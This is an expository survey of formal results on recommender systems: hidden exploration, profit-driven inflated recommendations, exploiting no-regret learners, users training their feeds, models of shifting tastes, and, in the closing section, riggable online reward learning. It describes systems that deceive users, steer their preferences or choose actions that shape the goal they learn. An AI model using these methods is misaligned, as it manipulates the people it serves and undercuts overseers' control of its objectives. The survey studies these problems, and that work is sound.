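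The claim that nobody will agree to try B depends on the assumption that users know their exact place in the queue. In the earlier case where A is worth 0.5 or 1, suppose the system always recommends B to the second user and gives later users whichever option proved better. A user who knows they are second will refuse, because they expect to lose 0.35 by following the recommendation. But a user who is equally likely to be second, third or fourth does best to follow it. In third or fourth place, they will hear "B" only when it is worth 2, which gives them an expected gain of 0.25 in each position. These gains total 0.5 and outweigh the loss of 0.35.

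### Whether hidden exploration is honest

If we carry over the narrow sense of manipulation from the route-advice model, hidden exploration passes easily, because users do follow its suggestions.

Under Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if another message would have left the listener closer to the truth, and this leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose A is worth 1, e is 2/3, and the system says "B". The second user's confidence that A is worth 1 falls from 50% to 40%, although hearing "A" would have raised it to 100%. The system could avoid deception by saying "A", but then this user would not try B. So if users know their place in the queue, a system that never deceives them in Sobel's sense cannot explore B when A is good.

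Defenders of hidden exploration can reply that the policy is public. A user who reads it knows that a recommendation of B means either that A was bad or that the system picked them for an experiment. Understood that way, the recommendation is not a lie. But the system has to hide which reason applies, because a user who knew they were part of an experiment would choose A.

Mansour and colleagues regard incentive compatibility as a guarantee of fairness. No user does worse on average than by ignoring the system, since anyone can still pick the option that looked best at the start. They also see an advantage over payment, which may appeal more to poorer patients in a medical trial and does not fully make up for a bad medical outcome. Trying B also helps later users. When A is worth 1, the second user loses 0.6 on average by trying B, but every later user gains 0.2, so three later users are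 enough to make up for the loss.

The main objection is that the system uses one person for the benefit of others. The guarantee that nobody loses holds only on average, given what the user knows, and the system knows more. When it has seen that A is worth 1 and recommends B anyway, it expects that user to lose 0.6. The baseline also makes the system look better than it would against a simpler alternative. With e at 2/3, the second user averages 0.5, the same as with no recommender, but they would average 0.7 if the system simply told them the first user's result.

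The system in the example can be compared to a medical trial, where participants know that chance decides their treatment and often do not know which one they received. But trial participants agree to take part. Doctors also normally start a trial because they do not know which treatment is better, whereas the system already has good evidence that its suggestion is worse for this user.

The objection is probably less serious when the people who lose from exploration also benefit from it. Someone who did not yet know their place in a long queue would expect nearly 0.8 from hidden exploration and nearly 0.7 from full disclosure, so they might well agree to hidden exploration. Someone who commutes with a navigation app every day is in roughly this position, because the benefit they get from other people's detours usually makes up for their own. The objection is harder to answer in the models,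 where each user appears only once and nobody asks the second user for consent.

Incentive compatibility also does not limit what the system is trying to learn. Mansour and colleagues note that a planner might want to identify the worst options, for instance to have them banned. Their method would then lead users to explore those options in detail, though users would not normally spend much time on them.

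### Bad suggestions for profit

A seller can hide bad suggestions among good ones in the same way. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev study a firm that knows which customers a product suits and also recommends it to some customers it doesn't suit. The same incentive could affect a marketplace, or a chatbot that takes payment for its suggestions. The paper cites press reports that Amazon changed its search ranking in 2018 to favour items more profitable for the company.

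In their model, some customers are picky and others are flexible. A picky customer is equally likely to be a good or bad match for the product and cannot tell which in advance. Suppose picky customers value the product at 110 if it is a good match and 30 if it is a bad one, while flexible customers all value it at 90. The product costs 75 to make, so selling it to someone who is a bad match destroys 45 of value.

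If the firm recommended the product only for good matches, picky customers would pay up to 110 when they received a recommendation, but flexible customers would still pay only 90. The firm cannot charge the two groups different prices in the same shop, so it makes its advice less informative by also recommending the product to a third of the picky customers with a bad match. The product is then worth an average of (110 + 30/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 90 to picky customers who receive a recommendation, so the firm can sell it at 90 to all of them and to flexible customers.

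Following this advice is rational. Customers know the policy, and for every three who gain 20 from a good match, one loses 60 on a bad one, so the picky customer who hears "buy" breaks even on average, as the second user does when e is 2/3. Customers with a bad match regret the purchase once they have tried the product.

Peitz and Sobolev prove that the firm makes these welfare-reducing recommendations when the production cost is above the value of a bad match but below the flexible customers' valuation, and the population contains both kinds of customer, with the share of picky customers below a threshold. In this example, the threshold is about 57% if the inconvenience of shopping outside the recommendation service is equivalent to losing 10. Above the threshold, the firm prefers to advise accurately and charge picky customers 110, while flexible customers buy through the less convenient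 channel. If everyone were picky, bad recommendations would only lower the price the firm could charge.

So a recommendation can be incentive-compatible under a public policy and still serve only the recommender. In hidden exploration, the user who receives bad advice bears a loss that produces information later users need. In the seller's version, nobody learns anything, because the firm already knows who has a bad match. The customer loses 60 and the firm gains 15, for a net loss of 45. Users do best to follow the advice in both cases, so one also has to ask what the bad suggestions are for.

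Banning such recommendations can make the overall outcome worse. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, an intermediary gives the advice and takes a share of a separate seller's profits, and a regulator requires it to recommend only good matches. With the numbers above, the ban achieves the best possible outcome if fewer than about 34% of customers are picky. If between 34% and 57% are picky, the intermediary responds by concentrating on them and leaving flexible customers to the less convenient channel, and the inconvenience does more harm than the bad purchases did. The ban never leaves customers as a group worse off, however, because without it the firms already take all of the customers' gains.

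## Proofs about users who learn or plan against the recommender

A user whose recommender serves someone else's interests does not have to rely on a regulator, because the user's responses to suggestions also limit what the recommender can gain. The proofs about this fall into two groups, neither of which defines manipulation. The first group shows how much a user who learns carefully from past results is protected from exploitation, meaning anything the recommender earns beyond what a fully rational user would let it earn. The second group shows how far ahead a user must plan for the suggestions to end up serving the user's own interests.

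### Two standards for learning from experience

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a principal who sends signals to an agent over many rounds. In each round, the agent chooses a response to every possible signal, the principal decides how to signal, and the agent receives a signal and acts. The principal makes no commitments, unlike the systems that hide exploration behind a public policy. It may know the agent's learning method and current responses before choosing what to send.

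The agent's protection depends on which kind of regret it avoids. Write vₜ(a) for what action a would have paid in round t, sₜ for the signal and aₜ for the action taken. A no-regret learner guarantees that, for every rule d that assigns one action to each signal,

E[ Σ ( vₜ(d(sₜ)) − vₜ(aₜ) ) ] ≤ R(T),

where the sum is over T rounds and R(T)/T shrinks to zero. In words, no fixed response to each signal would have done noticeably better on average. A no-swap-regret learner gives the same guarantee for rules d(sₜ, aₜ), which can also depend on the action the learner took. Such a rule might say, "whenever you heard this signal and took road B, take road C instead."

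Suppose a driver hears the same signal for 100 days. Road A saves 6 minutes a day for the first 50 days and nothing afterwards. Roads B and C save nothing for the first 50 days, and then B saves 2 minutes a day and C saves 5. A driver who takes A and then B saves 400 minutes. Always taking A would have saved 300 minutes, B 100 and C 250, so this driver has no regret. But taking C on the days they took B would have saved 550 minutes in total, so the driver has a swap regret of 150 minutes. A driver who took A and then C would have neither kind of regret.

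### How a recommender can exploit a learner who has no regret

Lin and Chen compare the principal's earnings with a benchmark, U*, which is the most the principal could earn per round if it announced a policy, kept to it, and faced an agent who knew the policy and always responded as well as possible. U* can be high even when the policy is bad for users. For example, the seller who recommends products to badly matched customers profits from people who know its policy.

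An example adapted from Lin and Chen shows how a principal can do better than the benchmark. The upper road is clear on half of all days, and the lower road is clear on the other half. The company that runs the driver's navigation app knows which road is clear, but the driver does not. The driver can take either road or stay at home and order groceries from the company. The company's vans use the lower road, so it profits from home orders only when that road is clear. Each table cell gives the driver's payoff and then the company's.

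| | Upper road | Lower road | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper road clear | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Lower road clear | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The company can gain nothing from a rational driver, so U* is zero. Home orders make money on average only if the lower road is more likely to be clear than the upper, and a driver who believed this would take the lower road.

Now suppose the driver learns every evening how all three options turned out, and responds to each signal with the option that has the best total so far on days with that signal. For 200 days the app truthfully names the clear road. Over the 100 days when the app says "upper", the upper road totals 10 and the lower road −100. Over the 100 days when it says "lower", the lower road totals 100.

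For the next 200 days the app swaps the two messages. When it says "upper", the lower road is clear, and within about ten days the upper road no longer has the best record after that message. The lower road's record after that message is still terrible, so the driver stays at home for about 90 days, and the company earns 2 each time. When the app says "lower", the lower road is jammed, but it has a good record after that message, so the driver keeps taking it until the end and loses 1 a day.

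The company makes about 180, or 0.45 a day. In Lin and Chen's proof, this daily amount approaches 0.5 as the driver's small payoff from the upper road shrinks. The driver ends with roughly nothing but has no regret, because no fixed response to either signal would have earned more. The trick works on all "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an option whose past total is well behind another's. Several standard no-regret methods are mean-based.

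In the narrow sense from the route-advice model, the app manipulates the driver on the 90 days when it recommends "upper" while correctly predicting that the driver will stay at home. The 100 days when it sends the driver into a jam don't count as manipulation in this sense because the driver follows the advice, even though those days harm the driver most directly.

### Why avoiding swap regret caps the gain

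A no-swap-regret driver would not keep staying at home, because taking the lower road on those 90 days would have earned 90.

In their general proof, Lin and Chen treat each pair of signal received and action taken as a single, more detailed signal. A no-swap-regret agent responds almost optimally to every such pair. Over the whole run, the agent therefore behaves almost like a rational agent facing a fixed policy, and no fixed policy earns more than U* from a rational agent. The principal's average gain above U* is at most proportional to the agent's swap regret per round, which shrinks to zero. This bound holds even if the principal constantly changes its strategy and knows the agent's algorithm.

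This protection takes longer to establish. In the constructions Lin and Chen describe, the bound on swap regret is larger than the bound on ordinary regret by a factor of the square root of the number of actions. Both bounds also grow with the square root of the number of possible signals. A recommender with more possible signals therefore has longer to exploit the user, and in the route-advice model it also had more power to steer.

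A weaker standard would not be enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learning algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more in total than the benchmark.

### When the user has private information

The cap can fail if the user knows something that the recommender does not, such as whether the user is in a hurry that day. The benchmark is calculated roughly as if hurried and unhurried users respond to the same policy. But a user who learns separately for each situation may respond sensibly to one stretch of the recommender's behaviour when hurried and to a different stretch when unhurried, and the recommender can profit from the mismatch. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues give a game in which an opponent earns far more than the benchmark from such a user,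 even though the user avoids swap regret in each situation.

They restore the cap with a stronger standard, polytope swap regret, which measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing whole plans, such as "upper road if hurried, lower road if not". The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations, and so does the number of rounds before the bound for their algorithm guarantees anything. With three actions and ten situations, there are 59,049 plans, and the guarantee, ignoring constants, starts at about round 650,000. They conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) proves a partial converse, that under a technical condition on the situations, a "reward-based" learner that fails the stronger standard is exploitable.

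Outside information also doesn't keep a user's responses unpredictable for long. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers a platform whose customers also read a review site that the platform cannot see. By watching which customers buy, the platform can learn to persuade them almost as well as if it knew how informative the site was. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so its average shortfall per round approaches zero. The result assumes perfectly rational customers who choose between only two actions, so it doesn't address whether a platform can beat the rational benchmark.

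### Whether suggestions alone can steer a no-regret learner

Carissimo and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that recommendations cannot steer no-regret learners, although rewards can. They reason that drivers who are no-regret learners settle into the same inefficient traffic pattern in their road network as rational drivers do.

The grocery example counts against the conjecture as a general claim, because the app steers a no-regret driver with words alone. But those words carry information about which road is clear, which is hidden from the driver. The route-advice model has no hidden road condition for a recommendation to reveal, so the conjecture may still be true there.

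For the claim about rewards, Carissimo and colleagues cite *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023). In its model, a mediator compensates players who stick to a target equilibrium when others do not, and adds a small bonus for sticking to it. Following the target is then always a player's best choice. Once everyone does so, only the bonus remains, and the mediator can make it so small that the average payment tends to zero. No fixed total budget is enough for every game. In at least one game, payments alone cannot bring the players to the best equilibrium, and the mediator must also give advice. Advice can therefore make a difference to no-regret learners, at least when combined with payments.

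### Users who plan ahead

A user can also try to influence future recommendations, for example by skipping a video to stop similar ones from appearing. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who do this deliberately but have limited self-control. A reflective "system 2" determines whether the user engages with a suggestion. If the user engages, an impulsive "system 1" determines for how long.

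In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Many other listeners do want the singer at such times, and the service, which maximises listening time, does not know whether this one does. It updates its estimate each time the listener accepts or refuses a suggestion. Formally, users move first by committing to a habit of accepting or refusing each kind of music. The service, which has seen many such users, then responds in the way that best serves its objective.

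To put illustrative numbers into Shirali's formulas, suppose a calm track is worth 10 to the listener and the singer 9, but the singer holds the listener for 20 minutes and a calm track for only 10. Most other users truly prefer the singer, so the service starts there. If the listener always accepts, each step is worth 9. If the listener refuses, the first step is worth nothing, but the service then switches to calm music worth 10 a step. With γ as the listener's own discount factor, the two habits are worth

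9 / (1 − γ) for accepting and 10γ / (1 − γ) for refusing.

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.9. In terms of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the listener must look more than 10 steps ahead. If r(b) is the reward from the better item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one, the critical horizon is

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

A listener who plans further ahead than this takes a one-time loss and gets the music they want, while one with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer, looks exactly like a fan, and loses 1 at every step. Shirali describes the short-horizon listener as aligned to the algorithm's objective, even though users formally lead the game.

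The critical horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good. If the singer were worth only 5, looking more than two steps ahead would be enough. Users in this model therefore correct a badly wrong feed sooner than a slightly wrong one, although small losses add up over a long session.

Whether a listener needs to plan this far ahead depends on other users. If enough people share the listener's taste and refuse the singer often enough, the service starts with calm music and they don't need much foresight. People whose tastes are unusual for the platform are the ones who have to plan ahead.

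### What an extra click changes

Now suppose the service adds a small button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs the listener 0.5 in effort. Shirali proves that a sufficiently patient listener will press it and also accept the singer slightly less than half the time. That first step is worth about 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 on average, compared with nothing for a plain refusal, and the service still switches to calm music afterwards. The critical horizon falls from 10 steps to 6. The general formula is

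[ r(b) − (ρ r(a) − c) ] / (r(b) − r(a)),

where c is the cost of the click and ρ is the better item's engagement time divided by the tempting item's, here one half.

With the click, the listener can show what they want without giving up all enjoyment of the singer. But they still have to refuse the singer some of the time, because the service maximises listening time even when it knows exactly what they prefer. A listener who accepts the singer half the time gives the service 10 minutes on average, the same as a calm track. If the listener accepted more often, the service would get more listening time by playing the singer.

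The less utility the listener loses by clicking, the more the click helps, but even with no loss the critical horizon would still be 5.5 steps. If the loss were more than 4.5, the listener would do better to refuse outright.

### Who should carry the burden

Users know best what they want, and a platform that guesses for them may guess wrong, so there is a case for leaving some of this work to them. But the users who fail in Shirali's model are those who plan least far ahead, and they may be the ones who most need help. The model also makes the task easier than it is in practice by assuming that users know exactly how rewarding each item is and that the algorithm has complete information about their strategies.

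A platform could ease the burden for everyone by adding a button, but a platform that maximises engagement has little reason to add one. In the example, a listener who succeeds spends 10 minutes per suggestion, when the service could have had 20. Shirali suggests changing the objective instead, such as to long-term returns or how much a user's life is enriched, but notes that this often requires inferring mental states from behaviour. Most of the burden probably belongs with the platform, because it can change the objective once for everyone, whereas each user has to train the feed separately.

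Avoiding swap regret is also laborious. The driver in the grocery example would have to track how every alternative would have done for each combination of signal and choice. Few people would do this, though a software agent could do it for them.

Shirali cites laboratory and online experiments by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues, which support the idea that people choose their behaviour partly to influence later recommendations. This evidence makes the model's strategic users more believable, but people may try to train their feeds without planning far enough ahead to succeed.

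Strategic behaviour also makes a recommender's data harder to interpret. The listener who refuses a favourite singer at work, to help the service, may still want that singer in the evening. A service that took the refusal as lasting dislike would misjudge the listener's taste. Shirali's model allows for such changes by treating the same person as a different type of user in each session.

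## Proofs about recommendations that leave tastes unchanged

In Shirali's model, a listener who turns down a favourite singer while at work changes what the service plays, but still likes the singer as much as before. Other models allow tastes to change, and count a recommendation that changes them as manipulative whether or not the person notices, objects or is worse off. Under this definition, whether a non-manipulative recommendation exists depends on the person and the catalogue. For one simple model, there is an exact test of whether one exists.

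### Tastes as directions

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* represents a person's tastes as an arrow p and each item as an arrow q, both of length one. Each dimension might stand for a genre or a theme. The person's liking for an item is the inner product pᵀq, which is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the person's tastes, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

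Consuming the item changes the person's tastes to

p + η (pᵀq) q,

rescaled to length one. The step size η measures how impressionable the person is. If the person likes the item, their tastes move towards it, and if they dislike it, their tastes move away.

Suppose a listener's tastes point at 0° and the service keeps playing a track at 60°, which the listener initially likes at 0.5. If η is 0.1, each play divides the tangent of the angle between the listener's tastes and the track by 1.1. After 10 plays, the angle is 34° and the listener likes the track at 0.83. After 30 plays, the angle is under 6° and the listener likes the track at more than 0.99.

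### Why maximising liking is too easy

A service designed to maximise liking therefore needs to learn almost nothing about the person. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if it keeps recommending any one item the person likes even slightly, its regret, meaning the total shortfall from perfect liking, never exceeds a constant. In the example, the regret is about 4.5 however long the service runs.

The service also needs to know very little about the listener. It can take two tracks that point in opposite directions, one of which the listener likes, and play one of them for a while. If the ratings add up to a positive total, it keeps that track. Otherwise it switches permanently to the other. Even with noisy ratings, regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. The service only has to learn which track the listener liked at the start, because the listener's tastes then move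 toward that track.

If the service plays each listener the track in the catalogue closest to their taste, their taste converges on some track. With a catalogue of 1,000 tracks, a million listeners who started with different tastes would end up with at most 1,000 tastes between them. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse and distinguish it from polarisation, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles, as happens in this model when everybody receives the same item. Mode collapse reduces variety locally and can happen while the population as a whole stays spread out.

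### Rewarding the recommender for leaving tastes alone

Dean and Morgenstern propose a different objective, which scores each round by p_tᵀp₀, the match between the person's current and initial tastes. The best possible score is 1, so regret is the sum of 1 − p_tᵀp₀ over all rounds.

Playing the closest track does badly on this measure. If the closest track is at 30°, the listener's tastes settle there and the service loses 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13, on every later play. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of plays. The same happens with any other single track the listener likes, unless it matches the initial tastes exactly.

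A random mix of tracks can do better, because the pulls can cancel. If the service plays item i with probability αᵢ, the average effect of one play is to multiply the taste arrow by I + ηΣ, where I is the identity matrix and

Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + … + α_N q_N q_Nᵀ.

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Tastes that point along an eigenvector stay there on average. They return to it after a disturbance only if it has the largest eigenvalue, because otherwise some other direction grows faster and tastes turn toward that direction instead.

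If the listener's tastes point at 0° and the recommender plays an equal mix of tracks at +30° and −30°, the sideways pulls cancel. Σ multiplies the component of the taste vector along 0° by 0.75 and the component along 90° by 0.25. Any sideways deviation therefore shrinks relative to the component along 0°, so the mix keeps the listener's tastes at 0°.

With tracks at +60° and −60°, the pulls also cancel, but the factors swap to 0.25 and 0.75. These tracks point mostly sideways, so what they add to the arrow is mostly sideways too, and the wobble from the first random play grows. Tastes then drift towards +90° or −90°, where a listener who had been lukewarm about both tracks likes one at 0.87 and dislikes the other just as much.

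With tracks at 20° and 40°, no mix leaves the listener's taste unchanged, because both tracks shift it in the same direction. The least bad choice is to play only the track at 20°, which gives a loss of about 0.06 per play.

### The exact condition

The general test begins by replacing every item that the person dislikes with its opposite. The reason is that a disliked item repels, so a track at 150° pushes this listener just as a track at −30° would. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a mix can balance at tastes v if and only if v lies in the cone spanned by these sign-adjusted items q̄ᵢ, meaning that

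v = w₁q̄₁ + … + w_N q̄_N, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

For v to be the dominant direction as well, some choice of these weights must leave the matrix

Σ (wᵢ / |qᵢᵀv|) qᵢqᵢᵀ

with no eigenvalue above 1, where the sum is over the items with positive weight. For the tracks at ±30° the eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3, and for those at ±60° they are 1 and 3. The tracks at 20° and 40° fail earlier, since 0° is not between them. A computer can check both conditions efficiently and choose the mix that holds tastes most firmly. (The test sets aside items at exactly 90°, which leave tastes alone because the listener feels nothing about them, but only until the listener leans slightly one way.)

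This requires a large and varied catalogue. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), models of this kind typically describe users with 20 to 100 dimensions. With 50 dimensions, almost every taste would need a mix of at least 50 different items that surround it.

When the test succeeds and the person becomes less impressionable over time, with η shrinking in proportion to 1/t, tastes converge to the target with high probability and regret grows only logarithmically. This guarantee also requires the items in the mix and the initial tastes to all point in broadly the same direction. If η stays constant, plays keep shifting the listener's tastes, which stay near the target without settling. The theorem's constants are also so large that, for the tracks at ±30° and with one constant at its stated upper limit, the guarantee applies only to a listener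 whom a single play moves by less than a millionth. Dean and Morgenstern's simulated example converges, so the method probably works under much broader conditions than they proved.

Variety alone does not leave tastes unchanged. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a recommender for users whose opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows a user with an opinion above 0.5 content at 1, except for a fraction ε of suggestions drawn at random from the whole scale. The random content keeps opinions away from the extreme. But with ε at 0.2 the average suggestion is 0.9, so a user who starts at 0.6 still drifts to about 0.9. The suggestions have to balance around a user's opinion to leave it unchanged.

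The listener ends up liking the music less when tastes are kept unchanged. Their liking for each of the tracks at ±30° stays at 0.87 forever, whereas playing only one of them would raise its score to nearly 1. A service paid by engagement would lose about 0.13 per play, exactly the amount the closest-track policy loses on the stationary measure.

The objective has two further problems. It does not measure whether the person enjoys the recommendations, so a single track at 180°, the exact opposite of the listener's tastes, would get a perfect score. The mathematics also works for any target in the cone that passes the test, so a service could use the same method to move tastes somewhere new and keep them there. Whether tastes should stay fixed is a separate question, which depends on what a recommender ought to optimise when preferences change.

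### Finding the initial tastes after they have moved

The service cannot hold tastes at their starting point without knowing that point, and each rating it collects comes from a play that moves them. But it knows which tracks it played, so if it also knows the step size, it can calculate how those plays would have moved tastes from any given starting point, and look for the starting point that explains all the ratings.

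Suppose the service plays the track at 30° and the listener rates it 0.87. The listener must have started 30° away, at either 0° or 60°. If η is 0.1, the play moves a listener from 0° to 2.3°, or from 60° to 57.7°. The service then plays the track at −30°. A rating of 0.85 means that the listener started at 0°, and a rating of 0.04 means that they started at 60°. A service that ignored the movement would conclude from a rating of 0.85 that the listener had started at 2.3°, and would then keep them there.

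Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the tracks played so far span all the dimensions of taste, no two sets of initial tastes that are close together produce the same ratings. Their proof assumes ratings without noise, and they leave a practical estimation method to later work. If an estimation error makes the target differ from the true initial tastes, their bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

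Estimating a listener's tastes is also hard to separate from steering them. In many engineering problems, a designer can build the best estimator and the best controller independently and then connect them. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* that this separation fails when each observation is a product of the hidden state and the chosen input, as a rating is in this model. The choice of track determines both how much the rating reveals about the listener's tastes and how those tastes change.

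### Menus and preferences that depend on past choices

Most services show several options at once. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a recommender that shows a menu of k items out of n. The user picks one with a probability proportional to its current score, and the scores can depend in complicated ways on the user's past choices. Agarwal and Brown aim to earn reward while keeping consumption varied. They do not define manipulation, but their results show which patterns of choice a recommender can sustain as preferences change.

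Suppose a listener's current scores are 1 for jazz, 0.5 for pop and 0.25 for folk, and the service shows two genres at a time. It cannot get the listener to choose each genre a third of the time. Folk does best against pop, and even then the listener picks it only one time in three, so folk could reach a third only if jazz never appeared. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give an exact test. For target shares xᵢ and current scores fᵢ, define the "menu time" of item i as

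μᵢ = k (xᵢ/fᵢ) / Σⱼ (xⱼ/fⱼ).

The target is achievable if and only if no item's menu time is above 1. Here the target is not achievable, because folk would need a menu time of 8/7, and even an item on every menu has a menu time of only 1.

If a long run of jazz has raised the listener's jazz score, the equal split may have been possible earlier but be out of reach now. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare their recommender only with patterns that are achievable whatever the user has chosen before. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee to keep up with a more ambitious benchmark, the best fixed policy for choosing menus. This holds even if the algorithm knows exactly how preferences respond, because matching that policy's later rewards can require an early commitment that the algorithm cannot undo.

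Some patterns are always achievable if the user never completely loses interest in anything. With 100 items and menus of five, it is enough that no score ever falls below a twentieth of the maximum. If scores have a high enough floor, every sufficiently varied pattern is close to one that is always achievable. Agarwal and Brown think this gives even platforms a reason to favor variety, since a user deep in a "rabbit hole" may be hard to draw back out. But variety is a different standard from leaving tastes alone, because a service that coaxes a listener who loved only jazz into an even spread of genres has changed that listener's tastes a great deal.

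The 2024 results also show how far a recommender can change people's tastes. If scores rise roughly in line with familiarity and old choices fade from memory, the recommender can eventually do almost as well as it would if the user's choices followed nearly any given pattern, including one concentrated on a single item. With two-item menus, a user picks one item 90% of the time only if it scores at least nine times as high as some rival. If the user's scores started out equal, the recommender can reach that rate only by changing what the user likes.

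### Penalising departure from a baseline

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) builds the no-action baseline into the recommender's objective. In its model, each person's opinions respond to their friends' opinions, their own inner beliefs, their views on related topics and the stance of recommended content. The baseline is the equilibrium that opinions would reach without recommendations. The recommender minimises the sum of penalties for departure from the baseline, extreme opinions, strong recommendations, mismatch between a recommendation and the person's current opinion, and different treatment of neighbours in the network, minus a reward for engagement. Engagement is measured by how well recommendations align with current opinions.

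If each weight is the same for all users and topics, the problem is well behaved when

D + P + M > (E + 2M)² / 4(F + M),

where E is the weight on engagement, D on departure, P on extreme opinions, M on mismatch and F on the strength of recommendations. The recommender then has a unique best policy, under which opinions settle down. In a simulation of 20 people and three topics in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), the weights are E = 0.6, D = 1, P = 0.4, M = 0.8 and F = 1.5. The left side is 2.2 and the right side about 0.5, and E could rise to about 2.9 before the condition failed.

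Above that limit, a recommender that minimizes the objective can make a person's opinions ever more extreme. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with one person who has opinions on two linked topics. The cost is zero whenever the recommended stance is a certain multiple, greater than two, of the person's current opinion. The recommender therefore exaggerates the person's current opinions, which grow without bound while the cost stays at zero. In other cases no best policy exists, because the recommender can approach the lowest cost but never reach it.

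Opinions can move away from the baseline even when the condition is satisfied. In an example with one person, one topic and the weights from the simulation, the person's inner belief is 1 and pulls on their opinion 0.3 times as strongly as recommendations do. Without the system, the opinion would stay at 1. Minimising the long-run cost brings it to about 0.49, because the penalties on extreme opinions and strong recommendations both favour neutral content. Keeping the opinion at 0.95 would require a weight on departure from the baseline of about 31 instead of 1. The design makes this trade-off explicit, but the platform still decides how much influence to accept.

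It also requires a lot of information. Mariano and Frasca assume that the system observes everyone's opinions, knows the social network and can recommend content with any stance. Their newest version partly relaxes these assumptions by letting each group's recommendations depend on only some of the other groups, but it performs less well.

### Whether real tastes move this way

Psychologists have good evidence for the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they become familiar. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) recounts a case in which students were hostile to a classmate who came to a course covered by a bag, but later became friendly. This supports the idea that exposure changes tastes, but it contradicts the half of Dean and Morgenstern's rule under which repeated exposure to something disliked makes people dislike it more. Much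 of the research also uses stimuli with no meaning for the participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them, so it is weak evidence about songs or news.

Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, whereas in their model a listener likes a repeated track more with every play. If boredom is the stronger effect, mode collapse may be much less of a danger than the proofs suggest.

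Alternatively, people may mostly ignore what they disagree with. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model influence as a bell-shaped function to reflect people's bias towards what they already believe. Broadcasting one message to everyone can then leave the population in either of two stable states, possibly with unintended consequences. In such a model, a service could not rely on disliked items to return tastes to what they were.

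The taste-vector model also assumes that people consume whatever the system suggests, and that nothing else changes their tastes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) finds that users who always click on recommendations drift towards the recommended stance, while users who adjust what they consume can limit the drift. But in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), content that users turn down still influences them indirectly, through other people who accepted it. A service that balanced each person's recommendations separately would miss this effect, and could change everyone's tastes.

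## Proofs about learning preferences without being able to push the answer

In the models of changing tastes, a designer sets the recommender's goal, such as keeping a listener's tastes unchanged. Other systems learn their goal from people while acting on it. Such a system can do well by getting people to give whichever answer is easiest to satisfy, even if their tastes don't change. In the proofs below, a system manipulates if its actions change which goal it learns.

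In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a system can learn people's preferences without being able to influence what it learns. Systems usually learn a reward function first and maximise it afterwards. The paper considers a system that does both at once, so it can optimise the feedback people give.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

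A child who must become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal, so it is worth 10 to a child who has adopted it, while medicine is worth only 1. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child cannot alter, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible world μ to a reward function R, such that after any history h of actions and observations,

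P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum is over possible worlds. The child's actions affect how much the child finds out about the world, but not which goal goes with it.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child in effect chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable because the child's actions change the goal it can expect to end up with.

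A third case lies between these. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker". The process is then unriggable, meaning that the probability-weighted average of the possible goals is the same whatever the child plans to do. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes a banker after asking her and a doctor after asking him, so the goal depends on whom the child asks as well as on the world.

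A music service faces the same choice if it asks each new listener either what they play at parties or what they listen to alone, and adopts the answer as its goal. Suppose its catalogue has plenty of dance music and little baroque. If it can predict that a listener will answer "dance" for parties and "baroque" for time alone, it does better by asking about parties. The service has then picked its own goal, even though the listener answered truthfully and their tastes didn't change.

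### What the theorems guarantee

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable. The system's actions can't change which world it is in, so its average expectation about the goal stays the same whatever it investigates.

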